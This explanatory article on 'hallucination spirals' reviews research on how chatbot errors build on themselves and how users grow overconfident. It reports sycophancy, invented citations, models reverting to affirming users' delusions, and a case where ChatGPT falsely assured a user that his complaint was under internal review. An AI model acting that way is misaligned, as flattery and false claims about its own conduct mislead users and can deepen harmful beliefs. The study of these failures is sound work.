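# Hallucination spirals: how AI-generated text and ideas can raise confidence beyond the evidence

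## What "hallucination spiral" means

A hallucination spiral is a series of exchanges with an AI system in which text and ideas build on an unsupported claim, and confidence in the claim grows without independent evidence for it. The claim may come from the system, as when a chatbot cites a study that does not exist, or from the user, as when a chatbot restates the user's hunch in better prose. Writers use the phrase loosely. Relevant research comes partly from computer scientists, who study the errors of language models, and partly from psychologists and psychiatrists, who study what people come to believe while using them.

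### Context, hallucination and sycophancy

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast amount of text to estimate what is likely to come next. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), describe a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or other short strings of characters. To write a reply, the program computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. After "The capital of Australia is", "Canberra" will get a high probability and "Sydney" a much lower one, but not zero.

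A model's context is the text it reads before producing a reply. In a conversation, the context contains the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own earlier replies. It records who wrote what but not which statements have been checked, so a date the model got wrong four replies ago can appear beside a date from an encyclopaedia with nothing to show which one has been checked.

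A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources, such as a citation to an invented journal article or court case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the way developers train and test models. Most tests give a mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who train models to score well on these tests also train them to guess.

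*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces an instrument for rating how reliable a model seems to its users, gives two further explanations. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, which would leave managing and disclosing hallucinations as the practical aims. The second is that, in a later stage of training, developers adjust the model toward replies that people rate highly, and raters prefer replies that agree with them.

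Training on such ratings also produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) adds that users engage more with agreeable chatbots. Sycophancy and hallucination are separate faults, since a model can flatter with true statements or invent a train time that doesn't please the user. But they often occur together, as when a model makes up a study because it would support the user's claim.

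How often models hallucinate depends heavily on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of the references it gave on scientific questions with a broad consensus. It also notes that vague or conflicting prompts raise the risk of hallucination. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that models might be hallucinating less, but that readers overlook the remaining errors, which come as plausible citations and mostly correct summaries.

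Whether such an error does damage depends on what the reader does with it. Reliance means letting a model's output determine one's answer, text or decision. Verification means checking the output against a source independent of the conversation. Relying on a model is often sensible, and as Axios pointed out, verification can use up the hours the tool saved.

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) collects the philosophical objections that a hallucination is a false perception, while language models perceive nothing, and that the word makes a program sound like a mind. Some prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without regard for truth, although that word also describes software in human terms. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a psychiatric commentary, notes complaints that the usage is imprecise and stigmatising. Mike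 Caulfield, quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, objects that people now apply the word to any mistake. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for such errors. Their scheme puts a reply such as "I am not sure, but maybe" in a different category even when it is wrong, because it gives the reader a cue to check.

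### A working definition

"Hallucination spiral" has no settled definition and no single known origin. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a published definition. It deals with agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a long series of actions, such as searching a shop's website. If the model makes an unsound judgement at one step and acts on it, the error enters the history of what the agent has observed and done, and the model takes it as given at the next step. The paper calls this the "Spiral of Hallucination". Surge AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, uses "spiraling hallucination loops" for much the same thing in programs that repair software. Neither usage requires a person to believe the error.

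Osler worries that people can come to hallucinate *with* AI, whereas the usual worry is that AI hallucinates *at* us by giving us false statements. The argument rests on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking and remembering take place partly in the tools and people around us, as when a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook. A chatbot can serve the same purpose as the notebook, but it can also affirm and elaborate on what the user writes.

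A definition that covers both the text and the person needs four conditions, and all of them have to hold:

- An unsupported claim enters the exchange, from either side.
- Later text or ideas build on it.
- Confidence in it rises.
- No independent evidence for it arrives.

In an invented example, a teacher thinks that pupils who sit by the window write better essays, and asks a chatbot whether daylight could be the reason. The reply describes this as a perceptive observation and outlines how light might sharpen attention. When she asks for more, the next reply names the idea the Daylight Fluency Framework, divides it into four stages and cites "Orrell and Whitby (2018)", an article that does not exist. She then asks how strong the evidence is. The conversation already contains the framework and the citation, and the reply describes a growing field in which her observation fills a gap. Her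 confidence in the idea has risen from one in three to nine in ten, and she is drafting a proposal to reseat the whole year group. Nobody has compared the marks with the seating plan or checked whether keener pupils choose the window seats.

Much of the added confidence in that example came from the framework, which contained no information about daylight. Similarly, in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, a ChatGPT conversation seemed at first to one rater to be reinforcing a delusion. On a closer reading, the rater found that the language was elaborate but the content was "the same thing over and over again".

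Suppose the teacher starts out giving her idea a one in three chance of being true (odds of one to two), and treats each supportive reply as weak evidence, 1.5 times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Ten independent replies, each carrying fresh information, would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58, and raise her confidence to about 97%. But if the replies would have been supportive whatever the truth about daylight, they multiply the odds by one, and her confidence should stay at one in three. If she is 97% confident anyway, she has unwarranted confidence, which means believing something more strongly than the available evidence justifies, whether or not it is true.

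Becoming more confident during a conversation is not a problem in itself. Willison describes Caulfield asking Google's AI mode for the evidence for and against a photograph being a real picture of Shirley Slade. The reply began noncommittally and ended with a firm verdict that the picture was a fake. The increase in confidence was justified if the evidence in the reply came from reliable sources outside the conversation.

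### Neighbouring terms

A single hallucination is one false statement, whether or not anyone believes it, and no further claims have been based on it yet. In one-off overreliance, a person accepts the statement, uses it and moves on.

Snowballing happens within a model's own output. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* for cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then makes further errors to support it, some of which the same model can identify as errors when shown them separately. These errors can contribute to a spiral, but snowballing does not require a reader. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes another process that does not require one, in which several models pass text to one another and a claim seems more credible as more of them repeat it. A person who later consults these models may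 mistake copies of one error for independent agreement.

"Delusional spiral" is the closest related term for what happens to the user. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to media reports about people who became detached from consensus reality after heavy chatbot use. Chandra and colleagues define it mathematically. In their model, a user is weighing a false hypothesis, and a delusional spiral occurs when the probability she assigns to it rises over the conversation. The spiral is "catastrophic" if she passes a threshold at which she might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination. A hallucination spiral can be much milder, such as too much faith in a marketing plan, and its claim need not be false. Some delusional spirals are also not hallucination spirals. An impartial source may, by bad luck, present a series of honest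 but misleading evidence, and a user who becomes more confident in a false hypothesis as a result is in a delusional spiral by the mathematical definition, even though her confidence is based on evidence.

"AI psychosis" describes a person's condition. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, use a version of the term only as a working construct, since nobody has validated it as a clinical entity. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, write "AI delusions" instead, because psychosis is a broad clinical context that can include disorganised thought and hallucinations in the ordinary sense, whereas a delusion is one symptom, a fixed belief that conflicting evidence does not shift. Yang and colleagues object to both words and, in a poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive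 Human-Chatbot Interactions*, ask for clearer names for what they regard as a mixed set of experiences. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, also write about delusions and propose the term "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot mirrors the user's language, generates highly personal content and validates what the user says without testing it against reality.

How far the clinical cases resemble the ordinary ones is an open question. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, regard the clinical cases as the visible extreme of a continuous distribution across the population. *A tentative top-level ontology of people believing false things due to LLMs*, an online essay, distinguishes more firmly between "LLM psychosis", which involves distorted thinking, and "misbeliefs", which do not, though it allows for a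 spectrum between them. It gives a persuasive example of a misbelief. Many people know that ChatGPT is important but have never heard of hallucinations. If one of them reads in a reply that they have made a scientific breakthrough, they can believe it without anything being wrong with their reasoning. This is why the four conditions above don't include mental illness. The continuum is a proposal, though, and overrating a theory about window seats does not by itself mean that a person is developing a psychiatric illness.

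### Hard cases

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* recounts that lawyers paid a $5,000 fine for submitting research containing invented cases they believed were real. Copying an invented case once and filing the brief is overreliance, but it is not a spiral, because the lawyer's confidence did not build over time. It would start to become one if the lawyer asked the model whether the case was genuine, took a fluent yes as confirmation and drafted further argument based on it. Asking the model again does not verify the case, because the second answer comes from the same context as the first. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, gives an example from the transcripts of Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who wanted to report the chatbot's conduct to OpenAI. The replies promised an internal review, and when Brooks asked whether that was true, the next reply falsely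 assured him that it was.

True facts alone can also mislead a user. Someone who fears vaccines might get accurate reports of bad reactions and none of the studies that found no harm. Chandra and colleagues show that this kind of selection can mislead even a perfectly rational user. The case still meets the four conditions for a hallucination spiral, because the chatbot selected the facts based on what the user already thought, and facts selected that way are not independent evidence. The name fits badly here, since no statement in the conversation is a hallucination, but exempting any chatbot that cites real sources, however one-sidedly, seems worse.

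The same process can lead to a correct belief. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some users become certain of the truth and others of the falsehood, with the same sycophantic chatbot. If daylight does improve essays, the teacher is right, but her nine-in-ten confidence was still unwarranted on the day she wrote it down. The definition of a hallucination spiral includes true beliefs because people inside the conversation can't tell whether theirs is true, so they couldn't use a definition that depended on knowing.

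Fiction and brainstorming also build on unsupported claims, but the people involved don't believe them. A novelist can work out the tax law of an imaginary empire with a chatbot without becoming more confident that the empire exists, and Shao notes that some scholars see creative value in a model's more imaginative output. However, the text may not show when someone stops pretending. In one of the 19 cases that Moore and colleagues studied, a user who engaged in repeated role-play kept pasting in a passage meant to preserve the chatbot's character, and the chatbot's replies began to describe the passage as the cause of real "emergent behavior". Similarly, a speculative business idea from a brainstorm can end up in a budget without anyone having checked it.

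When a model withdraws an error, the spiral ends if the user becomes less confident and also drops the claims that rested on the error. Often the user keeps those claims. The teacher, for example, may give up Orrell and Whitby but keep the four stages. The correction also doesn't always last. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports small experiments in which simulated users put forward delusional claims. Instructions such as "be honest" produced explicit disagreement, but within a few turns of the simulated user returning to the claims, the replies affirmed them again. Most of the tests used a single model, so they show that this can happen but don't measure how often.

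### The concern as an argument

People who worry about hallucination spirals claim that conversation with a model can itself cause someone to believe something more strongly. Their argument has six premises.

1. Models state falsehoods fluently.
2. They build on their own errors, which remain in the context.
3. People accept much of what they read in the replies.
4. The replies lean toward what the user already thinks.
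5. Acceptance and agreement raise the user's confidence.
6. Raised confidence shapes the next prompt, and so the context from which the next reply comes.

These premises imply that a person can grow steadily surer of an unsupported claim without any outside evidence. The last premise turns a series of mistakes into a loop. Chandra and colleagues build it into their model by having the user draw each new message from her current belief.

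Not every spiral needs all six. When the user supplies the claim, as the teacher did, agreement can be the main cause, with invented studies only adding to it. The step from agreement to confidence seems the most doubtful. People may copy an answer without believing it any more firmly, and they may discount praise from a source that praises everyone. A user who does become more confident may also stop asking, ask for the strongest objection, or check the mark book instead of writing a more leading prompt.

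The premises also don't show how common spirals are. Studies of different people doing different tasks could find that each premise holds for most people most of the time, even if the whole sequence seldom occurs in any one conversation. To show that the whole sequence does occur, researchers would have to follow the same person and the same claim over many turns, measure belief along the way, and record what evidence came from outside the conversation.

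## How a model builds on its own errors

The second premise of the argument is that models build on their own errors. This premise concerns only the text, so the experiments in this section measure what models write, not what people come to believe.

### From a wrong word to a wrong explanation

A model's context includes the words it has just produced. Suppose a user asks whether 9677 is prime, which it is, and the reply begins with "No". The model is now continuing an answer that starts with a denial. A denial is usually followed by a reason, such as a pair of factors, and rarely by a retraction. But a prime has no such factors, so any pair the model produces is a second error. When GPT-4 answered this question, it gave 13 × 745, which equals 9685.

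Zhang and colleagues, who published the example in 2023, give two reasons the first error is likely. First, models tend to answer yes/no questions before explaining, and about 98% of ChatGPT's replies and 96% of GPT-4's opened with "Yes" or "No". Second, a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, but checking whether a large number is prime takes many sequential steps. The first word is therefore close to a guess, and the model bases its explanation on it.

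Their experiment used three sets of 500 questions. One set asked whether numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 were prime, and all of them were. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The last listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly on average, and GPT-4 answered 17%. The researchers then took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

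The second step was meant to separate snowballing from ignorance, but it does so only partly. In the paper's printed examples, the right answer to the follow-up question is always "no", so a model biased towards "no" would have done well. Models also fail to use facts they can state separately even without an earlier error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the same model correctly answered questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from training. For example, a model may name Einstein when given a description of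 a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, because Einstein and the theory so often appear together.

If a model rejects a claim in isolation, that doesn't prove an earlier error caused the model to make the claim. A better test is to change only the earlier error and see whether the model still makes the claim.

### Planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs almost no knowledge. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even when the total was already wrong, so that one mistake would not automatically make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as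 the conversation went on.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models do worse in long contexts because of the length itself or because of the errors those contexts contain. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were close to perfect, so length alone did not greatly reduce their accuracy. Their accuracy dropped as the proportion of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

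Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same origin as a model's ability to follow examples in its prompt. People put worked examples in prompts because the model will continue in the same manner. A history full of mistakes also serves as a set of examples, so it can lead the model to make more mistakes.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted errors in a wider range of tasks. They wrote conversations in which the user poses a problem, the model answers wrongly, and the user poses the problem again without objecting. On 43 problems about shapes in space, the planted wrong answers lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. On multiple-choice tests, one planted mistake lowered the accuracy of three small models by 10% to 42%, and five copies of the same mistake lowered it by 24% to 62%.

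The planted answers in the multiple-choice tests were chosen at random from the wrong options, so many were mistakes the model would have been unlikely to make by itself. But after ten copies of the planted answer, each of seven small models gave that answer in at least three-quarters of its wrong responses to a set of graduate-level science questions.

The answers also became more uniform. Nam and colleagues put each question to a model 50 times and calculated the entropy of its answers, which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 2 if it picks four options equally often. For Llama-3.1-8B, entropy fell from 1.16 with no history to 0.48 after ten planted answers, and for Gemma-2-9B it fell from 0.86 to 0. Correct planted answers had a similar effect. So when a user asks again in the same conversation, the model may repeat its answer only because the conversation already contains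 it several times.

An earlier reply attributed to a model can sway it more than the user's opinion does. Nam and colleagues took controversial issues, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff, and recorded which side each model usually chose. When the history contained a reply in the model's name that took the other side, 28% of new replies switched to that side, compared with 18% when the user took it.

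These histories are cruder than real conversations, since few people ask the same question five times and accept the same wrong answer each time. They also mostly show models repeating errors, whereas in a spiral, later claims rest on earlier ones. *MM-Snowball* (2026) comes closer to that. It tests models that take both images and text, using five-turn dialogues. In the third turn, the user asks about something that is not in the picture. The fourth question refers to that thing as "it", and the fifth asks for a comparison or a cause. Models tended to stay consistent with the conversation rather than with the picture, and drew inferences that followed logically from the false premise but had no basis in the image. The teacher's chatbot did much the same when it went from an invented article to a growing field of research.

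### Errors over a longer conversation

A model can also make the first error itself. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took problems that models solve well from one complete instruction and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39%. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording caused little of the loss.

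Models often guessed missing details and answered too early, then relied too heavily on that answer after the user supplied the real ones. Performance in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could usually do the task, but they seldom recovered from a mistake made earlier in the conversation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of capability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, offer some support for this. They trained small models to respond to a split instruction as they would to a complete one, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Both findings are consistent with early guesses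 causing the loss. But these are mostly wrong guesses about what a user wants, and a model that sticks to one might still abandon a false claim about the world.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured false claims directly, using 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, for three turns in all. The model being tested is told to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looks for the source, reads it, and counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. For programming, the judge assesses each reply as a whole, looking for invented software packages and functions. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether a source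 existed and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim.

Hallucination rates in HalluHard, averaged over the three turns and rounded to the nearest per cent:

| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72 | 50 | 53 | 93 | 91 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 65 | 41 | 47 | 84 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 54 | 32 | 34 | 74 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, web search | 38 | 16 | 36 | 49 | 53 |
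| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 26 | 45 | 86 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30 | 29 | 33 | 29 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62 | 32 | 46 | 86 | 84 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 77 | 75 | 56 | 88 | 89 |

These rates are far higher than most users will see, because the questions are deliberately obscure and a claim fails if even one detail is unsupported. The change from turn to turn is more relevant to snowballing than the rates themselves. The rate rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, and fell in programming.

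Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many false references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299 (5%), Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%), and GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%). GPT-5.2 produced fewer false references in the first turn than GPT-5 but repeated a larger share of them.

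The count is evidence that errors persist, but it only weakly supports the explanation. GPT-5 never repeated about 95% of its false references, so literal repetition probably accounts for little of the rise. The count would miss new errors that stem from old ones without repeating them, as when a model describes the findings of an article it has invented. The questions also change between turns. Fan and colleagues say errors fall in programming conversations because these narrow from "build X" to "fix this function", which leaves less room for invention. In the other subjects, follow-up questions may move towards finer detail, where models do worse anyway. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the task at turn 100 is the same whatever the history contains.

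A model's opinions can shift during a conversation too. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on moral, safety and political questions, gave them a long task, and asked again. GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate with another model, 13.5% after reading long texts, and only 1.7% after researching a topic on the web. The five other models that did the research task shifted by between 5% and 11%. This suggests that an opponent's arguments move a model much more than a growing context does by itself. However, the debates were about moral and safety questions and the reading and research were about politics, which may explain part of the difference. Stated positions are also only outputs, and may change without any settled belief behind them.

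### How errors could compound

Some invented rates can illustrate how much self-conditioning might matter. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of making an error in each turn, regardless of what came before. Over 50 turns, it would make one error on average (50 × 0.02), and the chance of at least one error would be about 64% (1 − 0.98^50).

If the first error raises the rate to 10% for the rest of the conversation, the chance of at least one error is still 64%, because the rate doesn't change until an error happens. An average of 18.2 turns remain after the first error (counting zero for conversations without one), and each has a 10% chance of another error, so the expected total is 0.64 + 18.2 × 0.10, or about 2.5. All the extra errors fall in conversations that already have one, and the average in those conversations rises from 1.6 to nearly four. The expected total is higher when the first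 error comes earlier. It is 5.9 if the first error is in turn 1 and only 2 if it is in turn 40.

Sinha and colleagues use the constant-rate version to estimate how long a task a model can complete without a mistake. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of having made no mistakes falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 98% accuracy per step, that chance drops below half at step 35, and at 99% it does so at step 69. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the number of steps. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. It also assumes a constant error rate, which their own experiments contradict.

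It may also be wrong in the other direction. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, an online essay, reports that when researchers fit the failure rate of AI agents to data, it falls as a task continues. This is possibly because the hardest tasks fail early and leave the easier ones running. If so, the average rate could fall even while the rate within each task rises. Still, the 2% and 10% above are not estimates for any real model.

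### Wavering and reversal

The calculation assumes that a model never recovers from its first error, but evidence suggests that models often waver instead. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four small Llama and Qwen models answer a question and then reply to follow-up prompts, for 20 answers in all. After each answer, a classifier used the model's internal activity to estimate how likely the answer was to be a hallucination.

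The researchers' measure, SpikeScore, is the sharpest swing in those estimates. For every three consecutive estimates, they add the first and third, subtract twice the second, and ignore the sign. The largest result is the SpikeScore. Estimates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3, while 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.1. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high when the first answer was false as when it was true. In the case they present in detail, the conversation that began with a hallucination swung between contradictory positions, while the one that began with a fact contained only minor corrections.

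This is good evidence against the idea that a model sticks to every error it makes, but it has limits. SpikeScore measures jumps in a classifier's estimate and does not count reversals, and the largest of the four models has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Given one conversation with a false start and one with a true start, SpikeScore identifies the false one about 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, so some conversations with false starts must proceed without large jumps. A model that reverses its position may also return to the error later.

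Deng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Nam and colleagues, whose models settled more firmly on a wrong answer as the history grew. This may be because Nam and colleagues repeated the same wrong answer without challenging it, whereas Deng and colleagues followed a single wrong answer with varied prompts. If so, a conversation in which the user simply builds on each reply is closer to Nam and colleagues' setup.

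Even occasional recovery can substantially reduce the expected number of errors. Suppose that after each turn at the 10% error rate, the model has a one in four chance of dropping back to 2%. The expected total over 50 turns then falls from 2.5 to about 1.3, not much more than the 1 expected if errors had no effect on one another.

### Reasoning, search and newer models

Many current models write out intermediate working, which developers call reasoning or thinking, before they answer. This addresses the answer-first problem. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the models made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. The working can also contain errors. When GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, about 95% of its replies included a false claim that it could identify as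 false when asked about it separately.

In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, thinking removed self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when all were correct. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they in effect started afresh each turn.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that this protection does not extend to every task. They gave 11 reasoning models hard problems together with a wrong attempt at each, and told the models to check the attempt before writing their own solution. On competition mathematics, most of the openly available models scored 10% to 20% lower than they did without the attempt. Qwen3-32B, from the same family that had resisted self-conditioning, fell from 65% to 41% on one set of problems. The results likely differ because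 the models had to read a whole faulty argument, which is harder to ignore than a wrong total.

Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not restore their performance. Cheng and colleagues investigated why using a puzzle in which players make 24 from four numbers, where a program can compare the structure of the steps in different solutions. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong attempt than solutions written from scratch were. So a model can reject a conclusion and still reuse the reasoning that led to it. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the weaker models, became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own answers, but taking a majority vote among independent answers improved its accuracy.

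In the same study, one wrong attempt lowered the accuracy of the strongest models only slightly, by at most about six percentage points for GPT-5 and four for Gemini 3 Pro across four sets of competition problems, while GPT-OSS-20B lost roughly two-thirds of its accuracy. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, also found that GPT-5 recovered from errors more often than the other models they tested. However, a model's ability to carry out a long chain of steps was only partly correlated with its ability to recover from a mistake.

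Progress on split instructions has been slower. In Laban and colleagues' original test, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the others. They also wrote longer replies, which contained more assumptions that could carry over into later turns. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026) reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The improvement was greatest in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

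Training may help where general progress doesn't. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations that contained planted mistakes. When earlier answers in a conversation were wrong, these models were 43% more accurate than models with ordinary training. But they didn't reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes.

In HalluHard, thinking lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 72% to 65%, but made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek's. A higher thinking setting did not always help, perhaps because longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without thinking, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. The newest models tested date from December 2025, so the rates are more useful for comparing methods than for judging today's systems.

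Web search had a larger effect, halving the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, although it slightly raised that model's rate in programming and GPT-5.2's in law. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, and the share that the cited source did not support from 74% to 52%. A reader who checks only that the cited article exists will therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

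## How often people accept wrong answers

The third premise of the argument is that people accept much of what chatbots write. Most researchers who test this make a chatbot give wrong answers on purpose, so that they know which answers are false. Their percentages are easy to misread, because one may cover every question in an experiment while another covers only those on which people chose to consult the chatbot.

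### Following wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten seems obvious. Participants could consult or ignore a GPT-4o chatbot shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, with a short explanation either way.

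Shaw and Nave ran their first experiment in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave also pooled their three experiments with a small online sample, for a total of 1,372 people. Participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

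These figures cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. In the first experiment, participants opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it would give a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). The figures also include people who would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one, and participants without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles.

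The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Participants with a chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If it made no difference on puzzles where people left the chat closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the others (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That is a large effect, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 79.8% figure.

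In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that a model would nearly always get wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because such details seldom appear in the text that models learn from. Participants saw six questions and could decline to answer any.

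In the first of five experiments, with 314 people, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult a model called Step 3.5 Flash. In a repeat with 310 people, which used stored wrong answers from the same model, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. Three larger experiments, with 2,508 people in total, also tested the effect of paying for accuracy. Among participants not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with AI.

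Right answers fell by two-thirds, so many participants must have given up a right answer that they had, or would have reached alone, for a wrong one. If they had used the AI only for questions they would otherwise have left blank, they would have given more wrong answers but no fewer right ones. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it, as AI summaries do above search results. Unpaid participants then declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

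### Effects on confidence

People can copy an answer without believing it, but a hallucination spiral requires belief, so several of these experiments asked people how sure they were.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with a chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without one. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot. Access to the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. Their accuracy was 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. On this rough comparison, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the chatbot and about 20 points without it, so most of the overconfidence was present even without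 the chatbot.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one experiment, with 812 people, and found a much larger change. Without AI, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 29.6 and their accuracy was 28%. With AI, confidence averaged 75.9 and accuracy was 10%. "I don't know" answers, which people presumably rated low, made up 17% of answers without AI and 1% with it, but this could explain only a little of the difference in confidence. Even if people rated every "I don't know" at zero, the other answers without AI would average only about 36.

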